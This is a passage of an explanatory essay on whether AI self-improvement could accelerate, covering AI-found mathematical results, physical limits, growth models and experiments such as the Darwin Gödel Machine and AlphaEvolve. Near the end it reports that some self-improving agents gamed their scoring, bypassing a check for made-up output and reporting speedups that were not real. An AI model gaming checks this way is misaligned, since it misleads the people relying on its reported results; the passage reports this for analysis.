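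In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved the hypothesis false. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The expression multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. Anthropic describes its own version in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A research version of Claude found the central algorithm on 16 October without human input, while producing 14 million tokens (fragments of words) of output. The proof checker Lean has verified versions of both results.

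The new algorithm has no practical use. If we set C to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the multiplier is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2^100 variables. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every choice unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow expects that the algorithm will never beat the programs people already use for such problems. When those programs reach a contradiction, they work out which choices caused it and add a rule to avoid repeating them.

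P versus NP remains open too, because the new number of steps is still far from polynomial. The algorithm doesn't speed up the search for shortest tours, since translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

The hypothesis that was disproved in October was a supposed ceiling. Researchers had used it to argue that many other algorithms were close to the best possible, including the obvious way to find k people in a network who all know one another. Those algorithms may still be the best possible, but the arguments no longer hold. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), one of the blog's two writers published an old note about why people believe such conjectures. The first reason is that many people have tried and failed to find faster algorithms, though the note says this is "not mathematical evidence". For P versus NP, the writer was more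 persuaded by the fact that one fast algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. Some of the other conjectures have no such support.

The failure of many clever people to find something is weak evidence that a different kind of searcher would fail too. A proof is much stronger evidence, as the next example shows, and AI can produce proofs too.

### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up most of a neural network's computing time. Each number in the product of two n-by-n matrices comes from multiplying a row of one by a column of the other, which takes n multiplications. The product has n² numbers, so the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications.

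In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A larger matrix can be treated as a two-by-two grid of blocks, and each block as a smaller grid, so the saving repeats at every scale. Doubling the matrix's width, n, multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the number of steps grows as n^2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't be less than 2, because the product has n² entries to write down, and many people expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

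In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November it proved that no method can do better, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the argument is that a faster method could repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until it is smaller than another theorem allows. Several people have since proved the October result in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it.

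For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, the exponents give these amounts of work:

| Method | Exponent | Steps for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best by 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many people expected to be possible | 2 | 100 million |

The new method is therefore about three times better than the previous best at this size, since 10,000^(2.371 − 2.25) is roughly 3. The proof rules out the further tenfold saving that an exponent of 2 would have given. OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum of (n^2.25)/2 multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices, although the Lean version doesn't cover that exact figure. For n = 10,000 the minimum is 500 million, a two-thousandth of the multiplications the ordinary method needs.

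None of this makes real hardware faster. The exponent describes what happens as n grows without limit, and methods with very low exponents have such large constant factors that they are slower than simpler ones at any size people use. AI chips also have circuits designed for the ordinary method, and often spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them. The practical gains have come from code tailored to particular chips, some of it written by AlphaEvolve.

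Still, this is a clear case of an AI improving an algorithm and then proving that the improvement can go no further. People had already come surprisingly close to the lower bound, within a factor of three at this size, at least by this way of counting. But the bound applies only to the exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. It doesn't limit the whole system, because a designer who wants a neural network that needs less computation can use smaller matrices, fill them mostly with zeros, accept less precise numbers, or find a design that needs fewer multiplications.

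AI's successes also don't mean that every open question will soon have an answer. The October method came from a collection of 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that these were less than 10% of the problems OpenAI had tried.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum price for erasing information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, identified it in 1961, and a box containing a single gas molecule shows where it comes from. The molecule stores one bit, which is 0 if it is in the left half of the box and 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, we have to make it 0 whatever it was before:

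1. Remove the partition between the halves, so that the molecule can be anywhere in the box.
2. Slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in.
3. The molecule pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume it can move in, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree.
4. Adding up the work as the volume falls by half gives kT ln 2. The molecule's energy depends only on its temperature, which hasn't changed, so all this work leaves the box as heat.

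A cleverer device can't do better, because erasing the bit reduces the entropy of the box by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit

One joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures. Cooling the computer reduces the energy each erasure needs, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as this saves.

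*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note for the organisation Forethought, compares this limit with current chips. An arithmetic operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses 8 bits, and the note allows about 10 to cover the intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips at the time performed about 10^13, so the limit is about 3 million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

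The limit is also far above the brain's energy efficiency. The note puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations, which is what a brain performing 10^15 a second would do in about 30 years. Estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously, but at this rate and a power of 20 watts it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 1/600,000 of the limit.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. For example, if a circuit's output shows only that its two inputs are not both 1, the inputs could have been any of three pairs. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation this way, by working out the answer, copying it, and then running the calculation backwards to return its memory to its starting state without erasing anything. In principle, this requires no minimum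 energy per step, apart from the energy needed to clear space for the answer. But it needs extra steps and memory, and its energy use approaches zero only as the machine runs ever more slowly. Reversible computing may raise the ceiling above 6.5 orders of magnitude, but nobody has built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary ones, so the size of the increase is unknown.

### How much room is left

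Besides energy efficiency, Davidson and colleagues estimate how much software could improve and how many more chips could be produced. They measure everything in effective compute, which counts halving the calculation a program needs as doubling the hardware.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude left | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 | Comparison with human learning |
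| Chip technology | About 6, of which 2 use the current type of chip | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | A larger share of electricity and far more solar power |
| Chip production in space | About 9 more | Capture of all the sun's output |

The production figure starts with AI chips using 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses, which together give a factor of 300,000. Collecting all the sun's energy would multiply that by about a billion. The rows add up to 24 orders of magnitude on Earth and 33 with the sun's whole output.

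The software estimate is the least secure. The note assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 operations, which is 100,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, software could gain at least five orders of magnitude by matching human learning. Davidson and colleagues add between four and twelve more because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. Those are guesses and could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

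Even so, the ceiling would be close only if every row of the table were badly wrong. The smallest figure, for improving the current type of chip, still allows about a 200-fold increase in compute. But a system with a thousand times the compute may be only slightly better at research. Davidson and colleagues also warn that progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit.

Physical limits rule out infinite capability, which some simple models of an intelligence explosion reach on a definite date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) replaces the unlimited resources in these models with finite supplies of energy, compute, data and money. An explosion in Good's sense only has to be faster than anything before it, which requires far less than infinite capability.

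Yampolskiy suggests a more basic physical objection. If intelligence is a resource like energy, he argues, a machine may be unable to produce more of it, just as no machine can produce energy from nothing. But physicists have found no law that conserves intelligence. A growing child becomes more intelligent without anyone else becoming less so. Becoming more intelligent does use energy, but that energy can come from outside, such as from food for a child or a power station for a data centre.

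### The speed of signals

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A processor that performs three billion steps a second can therefore send a signal at most 10 centimetres between one step and the next. It performs at least 3,000 steps while a signal crosses a data centre 300 metres wide. Packing the parts closer together shortens the delay but makes their heat harder to remove.

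People face a much tighter version of this limit. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

The delays become serious only for the largest machines in the Forethought estimates. If a computer surrounded the sun at the Earth's distance to collect all its light, a message would take almost 17 minutes to cross it. Such a machine couldn't work as a single fast mind, so it would have to divide its thinking among many parts that work separately and exchange results, much like the community of scientists that Hall imagined. Building chip factories and waiting for experiments are likely to slow self-improvement long before machines reach that size.

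## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

If the limits to self-improvement are far away, how fast AI systems improve matters more than where they eventually stop. A better AI is better at AI research, so each improvement should speed up the next one. But each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

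### The growth equation

Most models of the process build on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the system's capability on some scale, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The power p is the returns exponent. If p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so capability doubles at regular intervals, like money earning compound interest. Each doubling takes longer than the last if p is less than 1, and less time if p is more than 1.

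The time a doubling takes is proportional to A^(1−p), so every doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Here are three cases in which the first doubling takes six months:

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 10 years | 50 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 years | 10 years |
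| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |

At p = 1.2, the doublings take 6 months, 5.2 months, 4.5 months and so on. Each takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote. Futurists call it a "singularity", another term from mathematics. Hardly anyone expects real capability to become infinite, so something missing from the equation has to slow growth before then.

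At p = 0.8 there is no such date, but capability still rises a millionfold in 50 years and has no upper limit. Improvement can therefore continue indefinitely even if it never accelerates in this sense.

### How research feeds back into itself

To see where p might come from, start with an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The power λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The power β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of A lowers the percentage growth a fixed team can achieve by 19%. A fixed human team's percentage growth falls as A rises whenever β is above zero.

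AI can change this by supplying the researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, sets out the derivation. Let A be the efficiency of an AI that can already do a researcher's job, and let C be the compute available to run it. Doubling the efficiency lets twice as many copies run on the same chips, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

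dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed amount of compute, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

In the example, where p = 1.2 and β = 0.3, doubling the AI's efficiency doubles the number of researchers. This speeds up progress by 41%, but ideas also become harder to find, which slows it by 19%. Together, these effects make growth about 15% faster (1.41 × 0.81 ≈ 1.15), so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If β were 0.7, harder ideas would slow progress by 38%, and the next doubling would take 1.15 times as long.

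Many papers report the ratio λ/β instead of p, and call it r. It is easier to estimate, because it is roughly the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles. The threshold is the same, since r is above 1 exactly when p is. (Confusingly, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent itself.)

In this derivation A stands for efficiency, so the number of AI researchers explodes, not their intelligence. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that treating number and intelligence as interchangeable oddly implies that some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

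### Generation time

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, an AI can't help with research until somebody has trained it, so progress comes in steps. The time each step takes is called the generation time.

If capability A starts at 1 and each generation adds A², it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth generation. A eventually exceeds every exponential, but it is still finite after any number of generations. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same start and time measured in generations, reaches infinity after exactly one generation, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. This happens because gains in the continuous version compound before anyone has built the system that contains them.

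An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this could happen. If AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in each generation, the first generation might take two years, the second one year and the third six months, with infinitely many complete after four years. For there to be an asymptote, the generation time has to fall quickly enough. If the generations took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, they would also shrink towards zero, but their total would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote.

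*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that an asymptote requires only that the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Adding just 1 to A each generation is enough if the generation times shrink fast enough. Otherwise, no finite gain per generation can produce an asymptote.

Generation times range from seconds for an agent rewriting its scaffold, to months for training a new model, to decades for replacing the machines that print computer chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they are likely to run out of improvements if the rest stays the same. The paper predicts that the generation time will reach some minimum. In that case, growth would start at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the loop, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off.

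This makes an asymptote less likely, but progress could still be very fast. If AI made research ten times faster and did nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress. Rising growth rates are also poor evidence that an asymptote is coming. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and this pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

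### Chollet's bottlenecks

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that feedback loops are common and don't lead to explosive growth. Better manufacturing robots can build better manufacturing robots, larger empires can conquer more territory, and richer investors can make more money. But when one part of a system improves, he argued, the other parts become bottlenecks. His main example was science, which he thought had made linear progress even as its resources grew. Physics had arguably advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years. As knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and work in narrower fields, and larger groups find it harder to communicate.

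Yudkowsky answered these points in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. He broadly agreed that science had not sped up recently, but blamed human institutions and brains. Every new scientist has to learn the subject from scratch, whereas software's knowledge can be copied. He also doubted Chollet's claim that researchers' brains were never a significant bottleneck. He suggested that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had no faster computers for their experiments, progress might speed up only 50-fold, which would still be a great deal.

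If thinking 1,000 times faster has the same effect as having 1,000 times as many researchers, Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speedup corresponds to a λ of about 0.57 in the growth equation. Progress would then accelerate only if β were below 0.57, so even his figures produce an explosion only if ideas get harder to find fairly slowly.

The historical examples can't settle the matter either. Science and the economy grew while the number of researchers was also growing, which fits a wide range of values for λ and β, and nobody had observed a field whose output was more researchers.

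*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the bottleneck argument more precise. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper reduces the total cost from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and further improvements to the same process can't help much. Progress goes through a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of an explosion and then fades. It would also fade if the process were close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

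Yudkowsky would answer that a sufficiently capable AI will start working on the second process. This is plausible if that process also consists of writing and testing code, but less so if the bottleneck is waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which questions are worth asking, since those decisions are much harder to check.

### Ideas getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence for a positive β. It compared progress in several fields with the number of people working on it. For example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years or so took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the pattern holds in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth needs an ever larger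 research effort.

But a self-improving loop can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If denser chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip researchers, and new factories had taken no time to build, progress would have accelerated.

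AI researchers have also made some of the easiest gains already, and each can be made only once. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Harder ideas also support Thorstad's doubt that growth would stay fast for long enough, because they could bring p back below 1 after a short period above it. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), cites Thorstad in calling sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. It notes that friction usually bends such growth into an S-shaped curve long before the asymptote, but adds that nobody knows when this friction would set in for AI. Yudkowsky replies to such arguments that growth with a limit could still overwhelm us, just as a supernova's heat is finite but would kill anyone in a fireproof suit.

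Thorstad also argues that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in fields such as chess. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds no clear reason to prefer either scale. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it equally weakens the argument that exponential curves are evidence of an explosion. For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much research a system can do, which neither chess scale measures.

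### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's main calculation, for example, AI models become about 2.5 times more efficient each year while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. Taking natural logarithms gives an r of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column of the table converts each estimate into a change in doubling time, assuming λ is 0.5.

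| Estimate | Basis | r (range) | Next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | 1 to 4 | 1.00 to 0.77 times as long |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 0.94 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.07 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.85 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.93 |
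| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.98 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also imply very different timelines. If the first doubling took six months, the asymptote would come after about 40 months using Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, but after 22 years using Tadepalli's.

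The data are also weak. Tadepalli's sources give estimates of efficiency growth that differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest estimate comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of model with and without particular improvements. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training, and a factor of only about 2.6 from changes whose benefits don't. If some algorithms become useful only when developers have more compute, the historical record exaggerates what software could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

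Tadepalli's own model adds a second requirement. It treats AI research as a collection of tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI only becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do, the human tasks eventually limit the pace of research. If it learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same compute has to cover more work. An explosion therefore requires the returns on both efficiency and the range of tasks to exceed 1.

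To estimate the second, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling would automate about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency is probably the tighter constraint.

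Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the ranges in the literature, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. That figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect whatever estimates have been published and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

### Can researchers replace compute?

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still need compute to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on compute and researchers, and the number of researchers increases 1,000-fold while compute stays the same. Research output rises about 266-fold if σ is 2 and about 32-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output less than doubles, however many researchers are added.

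Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for a loop in which AI can replace human researchers but compute is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, progress explodes if λ is greater than β, as in the simpler model.
- If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts, because compute contributes a fixed share of the research effort.
- If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as research advances.

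Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed team of people produce an explosion without AI. So if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion is unlikely.

They estimated σ at 2.58 from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is based on how the laboratories responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If they used much more compute per researcher, then compute and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other.

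But the models also became much larger, so experiments close to the size of the best model used more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of these large experiments instead of the amount of compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two versions of the analysis therefore give opposite answers on whether compute would prevent an explosion.

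There are arguments for both. Good researchers can learn a lot from small experiments and choose the large ones carefully. But developers may need to test ideas at nearly full scale because some of them work only in small models. And if a laboratory uses better algorithms to train a better model, those algorithms don't increase the number of full-scale experiments it can run.

The data are too limited to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this in effect holds the number of large experiments constant. A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and experiments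 used the rest. The two figures may define research differently, but if the later one is closer to the truth, the assumption was badly wrong.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop without first settling the value of σ. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their reasoning runs as follows:

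1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so tripling research effort triples efficiency.
2. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort again.
4. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported becoming about four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate. To reach 15% per point, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

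On these numbers, the loop was still too weak to accelerate on its own. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming much more useful to researchers, so the latest point may have been worth more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and could pass the threshold. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute. They find none of these reasons overwhelming and conclude that they "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration.

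Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold by treating improvements like infections in an epidemic. His reproduction number divides how much a small improvement helps later research by how much the harder remaining problems slow it down. The improvement's effect grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Suppose an improvement could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of this benefit survives testing, review and the training of the next model. If harder problems reduce productivity by 1%, the reproduction number is 1.5.

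Hiring more people or buying more compute can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory's speed therefore doesn't show whether its loop is growing stronger or fading. Burtsev also shows that the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect of a small improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime.

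The reproduction number can also fall as researchers exhaust an approach. In one version of the model, the difficulty doubles each time the remaining distance to the approach's limit halves. If the number starts at 4, it falls to 2 halfway to the limit and to 1 three-quarters of the way there. After that, the loop fades unless somebody finds a new approach.

Laboratories also learn from each other. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements, their combined reproduction number is 1.2. Measurements from a single company, such as those Cunningham and colleagues use, could miss this shared benefit.

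### When physical construction sets the pace

If researchers can't replace compute and ideas keep getting harder to find, further progress requires more chips. Software alone then couldn't produce an explosion, but growth could still be rapid. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at r times the growth rate of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. With r close to 1, efficiency would grow by a similar factor, as it already does.

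Better AI could also speed up construction by earning money that pays for more chips. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up, so several weak loops can cause acceleration together. For example, a research loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade by itself, but two revenue loops with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2 would bring the total to 1.1, enough for progress to accelerate.

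These loops are slow because they involve building factories, power stations and data centres. If this construction takes some minimum time in every generation, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, though growth may still accelerate for a while. If the industry can add only a fixed amount of capacity each year, and capability depends directly on that capacity, growth eventually becomes linear. Politics can also slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

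If AI researchers can replace compute, none of this prevents a software explosion on existing chips, but it would start at a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips multiply effective compute by 1.5 a year, greater spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a total of about 11. Without new hardware, only the factor of 3 would remain, and algorithmic progress would have to become more than twice as fast to match the current growth in effective compute.

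## What has happened when AI systems were set to improve AI?

Most estimates of the returns to AI research come from years when people did nearly all of it. Since 2025, researchers have also tested AI systems on improving agents and training code and on carrying out whole research projects. The systems found real improvements. Whether these were recursive depends on who chose the goal, who judged the result and, above all, whether the improved system was better at making the next improvement.

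### Agents that rewrite agents

A scaffold is the easiest part of an AI system to change, because it is ordinary code and a new version can start work at once. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own scaffold while the language model inside it stays the same. The process starts with a simple coding agent and an archive for its descendants. Each round has four steps:

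1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks that the parent failed and suggests a change to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of itself.
4. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. The useful changes were ones an engineer might have made, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or writing several solutions and choosing the best.

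These gains alone don't show recursion, so the researchers reran the process with parts removed. When the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made every change, the best score on SWE-bench was 39%. The gap between 39% and 50% is some of the best experimental evidence that a system can get better at improving itself. But the result also implies that 19 of the 30 percentage points would have come without recursion.

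Without the archive, every round had to build on the latest agent, and the best score was only 23%. A chain of improvements can apparently get stuck if it can't return to an earlier version and try something else. Each full run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so finding out how much of these differences was luck is expensive.

People chose the goal and the tests, and the agent couldn't edit the archive or the rule for picking parents. Recursion was possible because the agent's task and its method of improvement were both programming. Getting better at translating poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

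The startup Weco announced a similar experiment, AIDE², in July 2026. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, by the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), reports that one agent spent eight days rewriting the code of another, and the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. The roughly 90-fold difference in time is a poor measure of ability, since an agent works around the clock and engineers have other things to do.

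Weco called this the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement, though it claims only "Level 1" and has not demonstrated Levels 2 and 3. Beating the engineers' version is a strong result, but it is only one step. A better test of recursion is to have the rewritten agent do the next rewrite and see whether it does better than its predecessor.

In both projects, some variants raised their scores without doing better work. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine bypassed a check for made-up output, and that AIDE² produced speedups that weren't real. Eurisko had the same problem earlier, when one heuristic was credited with other heuristics' discoveries. Hidden tests and private scoring worked better against this problem than instructions not to cheat.

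*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) describes a loop for open-ended tasks, which have no automatic score. One language model with 27 billion weights suggests ways to divide a task among copies of itself, tries them and grades the results. It then trains on records of its own work. After two cycles, the model's performance per token (word fragment) of output was 1.2 to 1.6 times higher on four public benchmarks.

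That measure can rise because the answers get better or because they get shorter. A model that kept the same score while writing 30% less would improve by a factor of 1.4. Tang argues that the improved model is also a better judge and designer for the next cycle, which would make the loop recursive, but two cycles are too few to show whether the gains continue. Wen's survey of the wider literature, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that systems have become better at producing their own later updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet established that such improvement reliably accelerates.

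### Faster training code

Better training code can help every later model, whereas a better scaffold helps only the agents that use it. The best-known example of AI improving training code comes from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Engineers give it a program and code that scores the program automatically. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, the scoring code tests them, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for later suggestions.

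One of these programs was a kernel, a short piece of code that carries out a single operation on a chip. This kernel multiplied matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which produced the 1% saving in Gemini's training time, so Gemini helped to train its own successor.

The two percentages imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the feedback loop took months. The loop was real, but a 1% saving hardly makes the next Gemini better at finding kernels, so the loop was far too weak to sustain itself.

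Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

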